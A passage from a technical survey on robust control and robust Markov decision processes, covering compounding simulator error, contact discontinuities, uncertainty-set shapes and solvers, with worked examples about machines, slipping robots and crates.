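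Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a version of incremental stability is equivalent to a smoothness condition on returns. The condition is that for every reward in a sufficiently rich family, the return varies smoothly with the starting state, with a constant that reflects how fast disturbances fade. Smoothness for a single reward isn't enough, since a constant reward gives a smooth return on any system. So assuming a Lipschitz return, as these bounds do, is close to assuming that the controller already stabilizes the system.

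That makes it a strong assumption when it covers many policies at once. Dann and colleagues use one Lipschitz constant for every policy in their class, and that constant can be very large if the class includes a destabilizing controller. *PolySim* (2025), which trains humanoid controllers in several simulators together, makes the same assumption for any policy and argues that a mixture of simulators can be closer to reality than any one of them. For a deterministic plant, the mixture can't be closer at a single state and action, because its Wasserstein error there is the weighted average of the simulators' errors. It can only be closer in the sense of having a smaller worst-case error across states.

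Stability under one policy does not guarantee stability under a slightly different one. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when a policy is trained to copy an expert, its error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the plant is incrementally stable both on its own and under the expert's control.

### Avoiding repeated one-step predictions

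Errors compound because the simulator's output becomes its next input. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained a separate function for each number of steps ahead, so that every prediction starts from the real initial state. In the usual bound, an error at step h counts once for each remaining step. Their bound removes this factor but depends on the h-step prediction error, which can grow with h. They show that this error grows slowly for one class of models. In three simulated tasks, with predictions up to eight steps ahead, the multi-step model matched or beat the one-step model over 100 runs, but it required training eight functions instead of one. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) continues this line of work and restates the n-step bound for learned models.

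Xiao and colleagues kept the one-step model and learned where to trust it. They treated its Wasserstein error as a reward and trained a second function to predict the discounted total from each state. The planner then gave less weight to long predictions wherever that total was high. In a four-room maze whose model was perfect in three rooms and useless in the fourth, their method beat both fixed-horizon planning, which diverged, and model-free learning. Dann and colleagues later used nearly the same error reward to send the learner to places where the simulator is worst instead.

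### Contact, impact and friction

Walking and grasping involve contact, which can make K very large or infinite. Suppose two balls fall at 3 m/s, one a millimetre above the other, and each rebounds at half its speed. The lower ball lands a third of a millisecond earlier, and in that interval the velocities differ by 4.5 m/s. Once both have bounced, the balls are only half a millimetre apart. K is large here because it compares the balls when only one has bounced. Control engineers avoid this with a saltation matrix, which converts a small deviation before an impact into the deviation after it and accounts for the difference in timing. *Probabilistically-Safe Bipedal Navigation over Uncertain Terrain via Conformal Prediction and Contraction Analysis* (2025) uses one to carry an error bound across a biped's footfalls.

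The matrix doesn't remove errors in the impact itself. *Dynamics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Agile and Energy-Efficient Locomotion* (2026), which studies a hopping quadcopter, notes that when the legs are stiff, tiny errors in mass or bounciness cause large errors after landing.

With other discontinuities, the gap between the two runs remains after both have passed them. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) gives the example of a block landing on one corner, which tips one way if its centre of mass is slightly left of the corner and the other way if it is slightly right. Stick-slip friction has a similar threshold. Suppose a crate has a friction coefficient of 0.6 at rest and 0.4 when sliding. A steady push just below the resting friction limit leaves it in place, while one just above moves it about a metre in the first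 second. A simulator with a slightly wrong resting coefficient can therefore predict the wrong outcome.

The return can then jump as well, and the Wasserstein bound fails. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) calls the Lipschitz assumption on the return "indispensable" for this reason. Suppose a robot's return is 100 on a ledge and 0 just past the edge. A simulator error of 1 mm can then change the return by 100. If the plant's own motion is random with a spread of 1 cm, the same error changes the average return by at most about 4, because the noise smooths out the jump. This makes the return easier to bound, but it doesn't make the robot less likely to fall.

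Simulators usually soften contact. Parmar and colleagues describe a simulated 10 cm cube that sinks 12 mm into the floor at a stiffness comparable to MuJoCo's default, while real objects often deform too little to see. Softening makes the simulator's K finite, and the n-step argument needs a finite constant for only one of the two systems. But the discontinuity can then make D large, since the soft and hard bounces can differ by metres per second after one step.

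Learning the model from data doesn't avoid the problem, because neural networks tend to fit smooth functions. In simulation, Parmar and colleagues trained 100 networks to predict the velocity of a falling point mass at each of two contact stiffnesses. The squared error against the true dynamics was 413 percent higher for the stiffer contact. *ContactNets* (2020) learns smooth functions that determine where and when contact happens, instead of fitting the jump directly.

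Engineers can also calculate the size of the mismatch that softening introduces, because they have both the original and the softened equations. *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (Li and Chou, 2026) does this for robots that push and turn objects. In its softened model, a small force acts before anything touches, and the planner uses that force to find which way to move. But a plan made with the softened model can rely on that force to move an object the robot never reaches. Li and Chou bound the error that softening causes at each state and action, and choose feedback that keeps the unsoftened system inside a band around the plan.

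In 1,000 simulated trials of moving a bucket with two arms, their method never violated a constraint, while an earlier planner did so in 3.1 percent of trials. The average position error at the goal fell only from 15.2 to 14.5 cm. On real arms, the bucket stayed "largely" inside the predicted band. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in mass or friction, which also occur on the real arms.

### Measured constants

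*Robust Convex Model Predictive Control with collision avoidance guarantees for robot manipulators* (2025) estimates the one-step error by fitting error constants to recordings from a real Franka arm so that they cover about 95 percent of the data. *SPiDR* (2025) instead bounds the Wasserstein distance by the spread among randomized simulators.

K is harder to measure because it requires pairs of runs that start from nearly the same state. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) takes such pairs from a building simulator and uses the largest ratio of output difference to input difference. Without noise, this ratio can underestimate K but not overestimate it, and underestimating is the unsafe error. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) proves that its estimate reaches the true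 constant only in the limit of unlimited data. On hardware, sensor noise can make the estimate too high, because two nearly identical states can produce a large ratio from noise alone.

The Lipschitz constant of a learned policy is easier to estimate than that of a plant, because the network can be queried as often as needed. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) reports constants between about 0.2 and 15 for robot policies, depending on the task and the network. These constants measure how sharply the controller reacts to changes in its input, which does little to determine how the closed loop behaves, as the example with the wrong sign shows.

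Zhu, Ologan and colleagues (2026), in *Duty Factor Predicts Robust Constrained Quadrupedal Locomotion Across Gait Types*, come closer to the constant that matters. They compute how much a small deviation can grow over the planned motion of a four-legged robot, with the feedback controller running and a saltation matrix applied at each footfall. A value below 1 means that every small deviation shrinks. The value fell as the duty factor (the share of the cycle each foot spends on the ground) rose. Duty factor predicted the value better than speed or stance width did. At the same duty factor, walking and trotting did not differ significantly.

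These values come from a robot model, not from hardware measurements. The hardware test used a different robot and controller and counted crossings of a beam 15 cm wide. The robot completed all 30 crossings at a duty factor of 0.75 and 12 of 15 at 0.5. If duty factor had no effect, all three falls would occur in the 15 attempts at 0.5 about 3 percent of the time, so the result supports the predicted direction. But whether the real loop's constant was above or below 1 can't be determined from the number of falls.

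## Planning for the worst model: the robust Markov decision process

An engineer can use a bound on the return gap to evaluate a policy she has already chosen. She can also use what she knows about the model error to choose the policy.

Suppose a machine can work fast or slowly. Working fast gives a reward of 1 per step and, in the simulator, has a 2 percent chance per step of breaking the machine for good. Working slowly gives 0.8 per step with a 1.5 percent chance of breaking it. A broken machine gives no reward. Always taking an action with reward r and failure probability f gives an expected discounted return of r/(1 - γ(1 - f)). At γ = 0.95 that is 14.5 for the fast action and 12.5 for the slow one, so the simulator's best policy is to work fast.

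But breakdowns are rare, so the engineer's records are consistent with a breakdown probability anywhere from 1 to 5 percent for the fast action and from 1 to 2 percent for the slow one. At the top of these ranges, the fast action returns 10.3 and the slow one 11.6, so working slowly has the higher worst-case return.

The kernels that she can't rule out form the uncertainty set, and a robust Markov decision process asks for

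max over policies π, min over kernels P in the uncertainty set, of return(π, P)

The inner minimum is the robust return of π. Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973, but the standard theory comes from Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Both papers are about transition probabilities estimated from limited data.

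### What the robust return guarantees

If the plant's kernel lies in the uncertainty set, the policy's return on the plant is at least its robust return, because the robust return is the lowest return over the set. In the example, the slow policy earns at least 11.6 if its true failure chance is 2 percent or less.

This is a lower bound on one policy's return, and it doesn't guarantee that the policy is the best one for the plant. If the simulator is exactly right, working fast has a return of 14.5, and the robust policy has a suboptimality loss of 2.0.

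The robust return of 10.3 is a higher floor than the simulation lemma provides. For the fast action, the nominal and worst failure chances differ by 3 percentage points, so p = 0.03. The tight form of the lemma then allows a return gap of 7.3, which leaves a floor of 7.2. This floor is lower because the lemma has to allow for a deviation that loses the largest possible return, 20, whereas a breakdown here loses only what the machine would still have earned, which is 14.5 in the simulator.

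An uncertainty set built from data may not contain the plant. If the set contains the plant with probability p, the policy achieves at least its robust return on the plant with probability at least p, a result Grand-Clément includes as an exercise. But containing the plant means containing its whole transition kernel at once. If an engineer draws a separate 95 percent confidence region for each of 100 state-action pairs and the estimation errors are independent, all 100 regions are correct together only about 0.6 percent of the time.

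The probability is "at least" as high because the floor can still hold when the plant is outside the set. For example, the slow policy never uses the fast action, so its floor would hold even if that action really failed 10 percent of the time.

### The robust Bellman equation

For an arbitrary uncertainty set the problem is hard. Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst-case return of one given policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all cases in a reasonable time. The usual way out is to assume state-action rectangularity. Each state s and action a then has its own set U(s, a) of possible next-state distributions, and any combination of choices from these sets counts as a possible kernel. In the example, the set includes a machine that fails 5 percent of the time when working fast and 1 percent when working slowly, even if one worn bearing causes both kinds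 of failure. (The next section covers weaker assumptions.)

Under rectangularity, the best robust return V from each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a, min over p in U(s, a), of [ r(s, a) + γ × average of V over next states drawn from p ]

Iyengar derives the robust Bellman equation from tasks with a fixed number of steps left. Under rectangularity, choosing the worst distribution for the present step doesn't restrict the distributions at later steps. The worst-case return over the rest of the run can therefore be found by applying the worst next-state distribution to the worst-case returns from the next states. Without rectangularity, choosing the worst distribution now might rule out the worst one later, and the equation would give only a lower bound on the worst-case return.

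For an endless task, the equation has exactly one solution. Suppose two guesses V and W for the returns differ by at most d in every state. Take the distribution in U(s, a) that is worst for V. Under this distribution, the average of W is at most d above the average of V, so the worst-case average of W is at most d above that of V. The same argument works with V and W exchanged, so the two worst-case averages differ by at most d. Discounting reduces this bound to γd, and taking the best action can't increase it. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses therefore shrinks the largest difference between them by at least a factor of γ. This makes the right-hand side a contraction, which has exactly one fixed point, and that fixed point is the solution.

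Two comparisons show that this fixed point V is the best robust return, provided each set U(s, a) contains its worst distribution:

1. In every state, take the action that attains the maximum. Whatever distribution in the set then occurs, the reward plus the discounted average of V is at least V(s). Applying this at every step shows that the policy earns at least V(s).
2. For every state and action, fix the distribution p* that attains the minimum. On a plant with this kernel, the reward plus the discounted average of V is at most V(s) for every action. So no policy earns more than V(s) there, even if it tosses coins or remembers its whole history.

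The policy in the first comparison assigns one fixed action to each state, so a deterministic stationary policy is optimal, as in an ordinary Markov decision process.

The first comparison only requires the next-state distribution to stay inside the set at every step, whatever happened before. The kernel can change from one step to the next, so the floor also holds for a plant that drifts or depends on its past, such as the robot whose torque falls with its battery voltage.

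### A game against nature

The inner minimum can be read as the move of an opponent, usually called nature. The controller picks an action, nature picks a distribution from U(s, a), and the next state is drawn from that distribution. The opponent is a modeling device that expresses the requirement that the policy perform acceptably under every kernel in the set. H-infinity control uses the same device for linear systems.

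Nilim and El Ghaoui state that, with state-action rectangularity, the best achievable value is the same whether the controller commits to a policy first or nature commits to a kernel first. If nature went first in the example, it would choose failure chances of 5 and 2 percent, and the controller, knowing them, would work slowly and earn 11.6.

A robust policy is therefore also an ordinary optimal policy for the simulator with kernel p*. An engineer usually can't write down this pessimistic simulator in advance, because the worst next state depends on the returns that the calculation is meant to find. For a robot walking along a ledge, the worst slip is toward the ledge, which may be on its left on the way out and on its right on the way back.

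Iyengar distinguishes a dynamic adversary, who may choose a new distribution on every visit to a state, from a static one, who chooses once. An unknown but constant friction coefficient is closer to the static case. He proves that the distinction doesn't change the worst-case return of any stationary policy. He remarks that a decision maker facing a static adversary should use a policy that learns from its history. But p* is itself a fixed kernel, so learning can't raise the worst-case return, only the return on plants milder than p*.

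### Robust value iteration

Because of the contraction, a simple algorithm finds V:

1. Start with any guess, such as V = 0 in every state.
2. For each state and action, solve the inner problem, which is to find the distribution in U(s, a) with the lowest average of the current V.
3. Add the reward to γ times this average, and make the best action's total the new V(s).
4. Repeat until no value changes by more than ε(1 - γ) in a sweep. V is then within ε of the best robust return.

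In the example, the inner problem is easy to solve because the highest failure chance is always the worst. The first sweep gives 1 for working fast and 0.8 for working slowly. The second gives 1 + 0.95 × 0.95 × 1 = 1.90 and 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.98 × 1 = 1.73. The fast action stays ahead for 12 sweeps, until the estimated return of a working machine passes 7.0. In every later sweep, the slow action is better because the extra failures from working fast reduce the expected return by more than the extra 0.2 per step adds. The nth sweep computes the best robust return with n steps left, so even a planner who assumes the worst should work fast when 12 or fewer steps remain.

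The estimate comes within 0.01 of 11.6 after 97 sweeps, while the contraction factor of 0.95 guarantees this only after 138. Grand-Clément also bounds the loss in return from stopping early. If V is within ε of the truth, the policy that looks best under V has a robust return within 2εγ/(1 - γ) of the best possible robust return. For ε = 0.01 this bound is 0.38, but in the example the choice of action was right from the 13th sweep on.

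The robust policy chooses the fast action only if that action's worst-case failure chance is below about 3.8 percent. If more records lowered the top of the range from 5 to 3.5 percent, the fast action's worst-case return would rise to 12.0 and the robust policy would switch to it. The nominal chances and the lower ends of the ranges do not affect the decision, which is why the size of the set matters so much.

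### Solving the inner problem

With more than two next states, the worst distribution is less obvious and depends on how the engineer measures distance from the nominal model. In the walking robot's simulator, the foot holds, slips 1 cm or slips 5 cm with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the robust returns from these outcomes are 10, 8 and 2, the nominal average is 8.8.

An L1 ball contains every distribution whose L1 distance from the nominal one is at most the radius. For this set, the solution is to move probability from the best next states to the worst one. The amount moved is half the radius, because the L1 distance includes both the decrease in one place and the increase in the other. With a radius of 0.4, a probability of 0.2 moves from "holds" to "slips 5 cm", and the average falls by 0.2 × (10 - 2) to 7.2. If the best state runs out of probability, the rest comes from the next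 best one. Iyengar shows that sorting the next states by return takes most of the computation.

For a Kullback-Leibler ball, the constraint is Σ p(s') log(p(s')/q(s')) ≤ ρ, where q is the nominal distribution and ρ the radius. Instead of enforcing the limit directly, one can charge a price β for each unit of divergence. For a fixed β, the worst distribution is then q with each probability multiplied by exp(-V(s')/β) and rescaled to sum to 1, so outcomes with low returns gain weight. Substituting this back gives the dual form:

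worst average = max over β ≥ 0 of [ -βρ - β log Σ q(s') exp(-V(s')/β) ]

This replaces a search over a whole distribution with a search over one number. Nilim and El Ghaoui find that number by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. In the slip example, with a radius of 0.16, the best β is about 5.6 and the worst average is again 7.2.

For a Wasserstein ball, the price λ is per unit of distance moved:

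worst average = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ -λρ + Σ q(s') × min over states z of (V(z) + λ × distance from s' to z) ]

The worst-case model moves each bit of probability to wherever the return plus the transport charge is lowest. Moving probability from "holds" to "slips 1 cm" lowers the return by 2 per centimetre, while moving it to "slips 5 cm" lowers the return by only 1.6 per centimetre. With a radius of 0.6 cm, the worst case therefore moves probability 0.6 from "holds" to "slips 1 cm", and the average return falls to 7.6. In general, if V has Lipschitz constant L, setting λ = L shows that the worst average is at least the nominal average minus Lρ. Here L is 2, and the worst average equals this bound.

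| Uncertainty set | Radius | Worst probabilities (holds, 1 cm, 5 cm) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 0 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 8.8 |
| L1 ball | 0.4 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 7.2 |
| Kullback-Leibler ball | 0.16 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 7.2 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.6 cm | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 7.6 |

All three balls contain the plant from the earlier slip example, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where the average is 7.8.

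The balls differ more when the real system can produce an outcome that the simulator never does. For example, a fall might have return 0 and nominal probability 0. In the L1 ball, the worst model moves the 0.2 of probability to the fall, and the average drops to 6.8. In the Wasserstein ball, if a fall counts as 50 cm away, the worst model doesn't use it, because moving probability there lowers the return by only 0.2 per centimetre. The Kullback-Leibler ball excludes every model with falls, because any probability on an outcome with q = 0 makes the divergence infinite. A robust policy planned with the Kullback-Leibler ball therefore offers no protection against a kind of accident missing from the simulator, however large the radius.

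Reversing the two distributions in the divergence changes this. Nilim and El Ghaoui's likelihood sets, built from counts of observed transitions, use the reversed order. At the same radius of 0.16, such a set allows a probability of up to 15 percent for an outcome never observed.

An engineer can replace a set with a simpler one that contains it without losing the guarantee. For example, an L1 ball of radius √(2ρ) contains the Kullback-Leibler ball of radius ρ, and using it instead lowers the floor in the slip example from 7.2 to 6.5. Iyengar also solves the problem for a set based on squared differences that lies inside the Kullback-Leibler ball, but using that set instead can leave out a plant that the original contained.

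### Solvers and their scale

The inner problem makes each sweep take longer but doesn't increase the number of sweeps. In Iyengar's tests on randomly generated problems with 10 actions and γ = 0.9, ordinary and robust value iteration both needed about 154 sweeps because they contract by the same factor. The robust version took a little less than twice as long with 500 states and almost five times as long with 2,000 states (650 seconds against 136). Iyengar cautions that he had not optimized the code.

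He also compared policies on random problems about when to stop a process. Robust policies built for 95 percent confidence regions gave up about 15 percent of the nominal return, and their worst-case return was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. The robust policy could not have done worse in the worst case, since it maximizes worst-case return over the same regions. The more useful finding is that the two policies differed in only a few states.

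Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2025), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, report a prototype that solves problems with a million states in under a minute, several orders of magnitude faster than existing tools. It accepts L1 and L2 balls, interval ranges like those in the machine example, and polytopes (sets bounded by linear inequalities). It is fast because it uses the theory of games against nature without constructing the game, which would need extra states for nature's moves. It also continuously reports the precision of its current answer, so a user can stop it early and still have a valid bound. For engineers who want established software, Suilen, Badings and colleagues, in a survey subtitled *A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet*, point to Prism and Storm, two programs for verifying probabilistic systems.

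Planning is harder when the ambiguity set links the actions available in a state. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, study sets in which all the actions in a state share one budget of deviation, so nature can't make every action as bad as possible at once. The best policy may then have to randomize, and solving each inner problem separately no longer gives the best action. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann reduce each update to a small number of projections, each of which finds the distribution closest to the nominal one among those that meet a given condition. With L1, L2 and divergence-based budgets, their algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial optimization software, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary planning.

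An earlier method replaces nature with a penalty term and runs almost as fast as ordinary planning. However, its worst-case "probabilities" may be negative or not sum to 1, in which case the policy guards against transition kernels that can't exist.

### Continuous and very large state spaces

A million states is enough for three state variables at 100 levels each. A robot arm with six joints has 12 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and even 10 levels each would make a trillion states. One response is to divide the space into coarse cells and include the resulting error in the uncertainty set, so that the robust policy also guards against that error. Ho and colleagues list this among the uses of robust planning.

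The other response is function approximation, which replaces the table of values with a neural network or another formula with adjustable parameters. In each sweep, the algorithm samples some states, computes the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation there, and refits the function to the results. It then has to solve the inner problem without a list of all next states, which the dual forms make possible. For a Kullback-Leibler ball, the algorithm only needs to average exp(-V/β) over random next states from the simulator.

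That average depends heavily on rare bad outcomes. With 10 samples per state in the slip example, there is a 35 percent chance that none of them is a long slip, and the calculation then gives long slips zero probability. Since the logarithm is concave, the estimated floor is also too high on average, which is the unsafe direction.

Contamination sets are easier to handle. With probability 1 - R the next state comes from the nominal model, and with probability R it can be any state. The worst-case average of V is (1 - R) times the nominal average plus R times the lowest value of V in any state. If that lowest value is 0, say for a broken machine, robust planning is the same as ordinary planning with γ(1 - R) in place of γ. At γ = 0.99, R = 0.01 roughly halves the effective horizon, as the loose tile did. An engineer who trains with a slightly lower discount factor is therefore planning for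 this kind of model error, whether or not she intends to. Ho and colleagues cite a method that trains policies for contamination sets directly, by adjusting the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the robust return.

Function approximation can invalidate the guarantee. The contraction argument bounds the largest error over all states, but fitting a function to samples usually reduces the average error and can increase the largest. The sweeps may then fail to converge, and the fitted V may exceed the true robust return.

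A check after training can restore the floor. Iyengar shows that if a function V satisfies

V(s) ≤ r(s, π(s)) + γ × worst average of V over next states

at every state, then V is nowhere above the robust return of policy π. It doesn't matter how someone found V. If the inequality fails by at most δ, subtracting δ/(1 - γ) from V repairs it, so at γ = 0.99 a violation of 0.01 lowers the floor by 1. The difficulty is the phrase "at every state". A test on a million sampled states of a 12-variable arm leaves almost all of the state space unchecked, and the policy may visit any part of it.

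## Uncertainty-set shape and the cost of caution

The robust Bellman equation requires rectangularity, which lets the worst case combine a different transition kernel for every state and action. Physical parameters rarely vary like that. A floor has the same friction coefficient wherever a robot walks on it, but a rectangular uncertainty set includes floors that are slippery whenever the robot needs grip and rough whenever it needs to slide something.

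### One floor, two friction coefficients

Suppose a robot moves a crate by alternately taking a step and shoving the crate, and earns 1 for each action. On a slippery floor it is more likely to fall while stepping. On a rough floor the crate catches, and the robot is more likely to fall while shoving. The engineer doesn't know the friction coefficient, but over its possible range the chance a of falling during a step runs from 1 to 5 percent, and the chance b of falling during a shove is always 6 percent minus a. A fall ends the run. Starting with a step, the return is

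(1 + γ(1 - a)) / (1 - γ²(1 - a)(1 - b))

With γ = 0.95:

| Floor | Fall chance, step (a) | Fall chance, shove (b) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery | 5% | 1% | 12.58 |
| Middle | 3% | 3% | 12.74 |
| Rough | 1% | 5% | 12.83 |
| Rectangular worst case | 5% | 5% | 10.26 |

Every floor in the range gives a return of at least 12.58. The rectangular worst case is lower, at 10.26, because it combines a slippery floor for each step with a rough floor for each shove.

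This can change the decision. Suppose the robot also has a careful mode, which earns 0.85 per action and has a 2 percent chance of a fall on any floor, for a return of 12.32. A planner with the rectangular set chooses the careful mode in both states, even though the normal mode would earn at least 0.26 more on every floor in the range. Conservatism is the return that a policy gives up on the plant by guarding against models that don't occur. Here it is 0.42 if the true floor is the middle one.

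Rectangularity adds no conservatism if the same parameter value is worst in every state. If a slippery floor raised the chance of a fall to 5 percent during both actions, the return on a real floor would be 10.26. A rectangular set is also reasonable when friction changes from patch to patch, as on a floor with puddles. The guarantee for plants that drift depends on the same freedom to vary the parameter between states.

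### Sets that link states and actions

Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, distinguish the two standard uncertainty-set shapes by when nature chooses the next-state distribution. Under state-action rectangularity, nature chooses after seeing the controller's action. Under s-rectangularity, nature must commit to a distribution for every action in the state before seeing which one the controller takes, although it still chooses separately for each state. The second version is often more realistic because, for example, a floor doesn't react to a robot's choice of action.

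Suppose a robot can pass a pillar on the left or the right. The floor on one side is waxed, which adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a slip, but the engineer doesn't know which side. In a state-action rectangular set both sides can be waxed, so the worst-case increase is 20 points whatever the robot does. An s-rectangular set can limit the total increase across both sides to 20 points. If the robot then tosses a coin, its average increase is 10 points wherever the wax is, though it still faces all 20 when it picks the waxed side. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) showed that the best policy for an s-rectangular set may have to randomize for this reason.

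The radii of s-rectangular and state-action-rectangular sets are not directly comparable. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) uses a common definition of the s-rectangular set, in which the budget for a state is the radius times the number of actions. At the same radius, this set contains the state-action-rectangular set, so switching to it can make the planner more cautious.

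Neither shape helps with the crate, because the friction coefficient links two states. In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) proposed factor sets to link states. Every next-state distribution is a weighted average of r shared distributions, called factors. The weights are known, and nature picks each factor separately, which makes the set r-rectangular. For example, an engineer may know how often a robot slips in each state but not where it ends up, and may assume that slipping leads to the same distribution of next states from every state. Any state-action rectangular set is also a factor set, with one factor for each state and action.

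Their experiments compared policies planned with a factor set and with an s-rectangular set, and the factor policy had better worst-case and nominal returns. But Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, later proved that a factor set gives exactly the same robust returns as the smallest rectangular set containing it, provided that rewards don't depend on the next state. The weights can't be negative, so a factor that leads to lower returns lowers them in every state that uses it, and the same choice of factors is worst everywhere. The improvement in the experiments must therefore have come from the particular s-rectangular set used, which can't have been the smallest one. The nonnegative weights also mean that factor sets can't express a friction coefficient that hurts stepping and helps shoving.

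The k-rectangular sets that Mannor and others introduced in 2016 let the uncertainty in one state depend on how the kernel has deviated in the states visited earlier. Whatever those deviations were, the set of remaining possibilities must be one of at most k sets. For example, if gusts can disturb a drone at no more than three steps of a flight, the number still to come is at most 3, 2, 1 or 0, so k is 4. The planner adds this number to the state and plans as usual, with four times as many states. The resulting policy depends on history, so the drone can fly closer to a wall after the third gust. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that researchers have analysed these sets only for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The sets suit rare disturbances better than an unknown constant such as friction.

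### Why general sets are hard

Wiesemann and colleagues proved that computing the worst-case return is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, and Ou and Bi give another proof based on logical satisfiability. A version of this idea starts with a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". A process picks a condition at random and tests its three parts in turn. At each part, the process stops without reward with a probability equal to the part's truth value, which nature sets between 0 and 1. If no part stops it, the process pays 1. The worst-case return is 0 exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition, and no known algorithm decides that quickly for every list. With a rectangular set the problem is trivial, because nature could make A true in one condition and false in another.

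A policy's worst-case return is hard to find when there are many shared parameters. With one friction coefficient, an engineer can compute the return at 100 values across the range and take the lowest. If the return varies smoothly, it can't be much lower between those values. With ten shared parameters, testing 100 values of each would require 10²⁰ combinations.

Choosing a policy is harder than evaluating one. *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models of the Parameters* (Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2021) presents methods for choosing a policy that maximizes either the average or the worst return across a list of candidate models. Earlier methods solved the problem as a mixed-integer program and could handle only small instances. The newer methods split the problem by model and can handle more models.

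Dynamic programming can't solve the general problem exactly, because the robust Bellman equation solves a separate minimization in each state. The resulting minima describe a real worst case only if a single kernel in the set attains all of them. For the crate, the worst case is a = 5 percent for the step and a = 1 percent for the shove, so no single floor attains both. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that among closed convex sets, only s-rectangular and state-action rectangular ones have this property for every policy and every reward. If rewards don't depend on the next state, some other sets also have it, but they give the same robust returns as a rectangular set.

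So an engineer who wants the analysis to account for the shared friction coefficient has to enlarge the state, as with the gusts, or use a method other than dynamic programming. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) gives two methods for finding a policy's worst-case return. A randomized search reaches the true worst case but is inefficient, and an efficient method gives only an approximation, whose error grows as the set gets further from rectangular.

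The uncertainty sets that make the best use of limited data are often not rectangular. Suppose the return depends equally on 100 independently estimated numbers. For separate ranges to all hold at once with 95 percent probability, each must extend about 3.5 standard errors to either side, and in the rectangular worst case every number is at the harmful end of its range. A joint 95 percent region allows all 100 to be off in the harmful direction by only about 1.1 standard errors each, so the worst-case loss is about a third as large.

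Planning with rectangular uncertainty sets takes more sweeps as the effective horizon grows, so a discount factor of 0.999 needs roughly 50 times as many as 0.95. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) studies the problem of deciding exactly whether the robust return exceeds a given threshold. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would also settle a long-open question about parity games, a type of infinite game on a graph.

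### The radius as a dial

A radius of zero gives ordinary planning on the simulator, while a larger radius can lower nominal return to improve worst-case return. In the earlier machine example, working fast has a nominal failure chance of 2 percent and a highest plausible chance of 5 percent. For working slowly, these chances are 1.5 and 2 percent. If the engineer scales the margins between the nominal and highest plausible chances by the same factor, the robust policy works fast up to a factor of 0.5 and slowly above it. If the simulator is right, the return is 14.5 for working fast and 12.5 for working slowly. At a factor of 0.5, both actions have a worst-case return of 12.0.

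The policy therefore changes in jumps as the factor grows. Raising the factor from 0.6 to 1 leaves the policy and its return on the plant unchanged, but lowers the guaranteed return from 11.9 to 11.6 because the guarantee covers more plants. In a problem with many states, the policy switches at different radii in different states, so the trade-off looks smoother. An engineer can plan at several radii and compare the nominal and worst-case returns, but she needs data from the plant to measure how wrong the simulator is.

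### Criteria other than the worst case

The other criteria need more than a set. Most of them require a belief, meaning a probability for each possible kernel. Suppose the engineer of the fast and slow machine thinks that one of three models is right:

| Model | Probability | Failure chance, fast | Failure chance, slow | Return, fast | Return, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 70% | 2% | 1.5% | 14.49 | 12.45 |
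| Worn | 20% | 3% | 1.75% | 12.74 | 12.01 |
| Badly worn | 10% | 5% | 2% | 10.26 | 11.59 |

The choice between working fast and working slowly depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Fast | Slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the models | 13.72 | 12.28 | Fast |
| Half nominal, half worst case | 12.37 | 12.02 | Fast |
| Return reached with 90% probability | 12.74 | 12.01 | Fast |
| Average over the worst 20% (CVaR) | 11.50 | 11.80 | Slow |
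| Worst case | 10.26 | 11.59 | Slow |

Domain randomization trains a policy on many randomly drawn simulators and optimizes its average performance across them. This offers no protection if the plant is one of the models on which the policy performs badly.

**Percentile criteria.** The planner looks for the highest return y that the policy reaches with a chosen probability:

max over π and y of y, subject to Prob[return(π, P) ≥ y] ≥ 1 - δ

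Here P is drawn from the belief. An engineer can describe the result to a customer as a return y that the machine reaches with 90 percent confidence. This criterion is also less conservative than robust planning. The robust return over any set that holds 90 percent of the belief is one possible y, so the best y is at least as high. The difference can be large because independent errors partly cancel. In the example with 100 estimated numbers, the average harmful error has a 5 percent chance of exceeding 0.16 standard errors, whereas the joint region allows an average of 1.1 and the separate ranges allow 3.5.

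The drawback is that the criterion ignores how bad the remaining cases are. In the table, the fast action would still score 12.74 if the badly worn machine failed on the first step. The criterion can also be hard to compute. In 2010, Delage and Mannor found that some forms of these criteria for Markov decision processes are easy to solve and others are highly intractable.

**Weighted mix.** The planner maximizes

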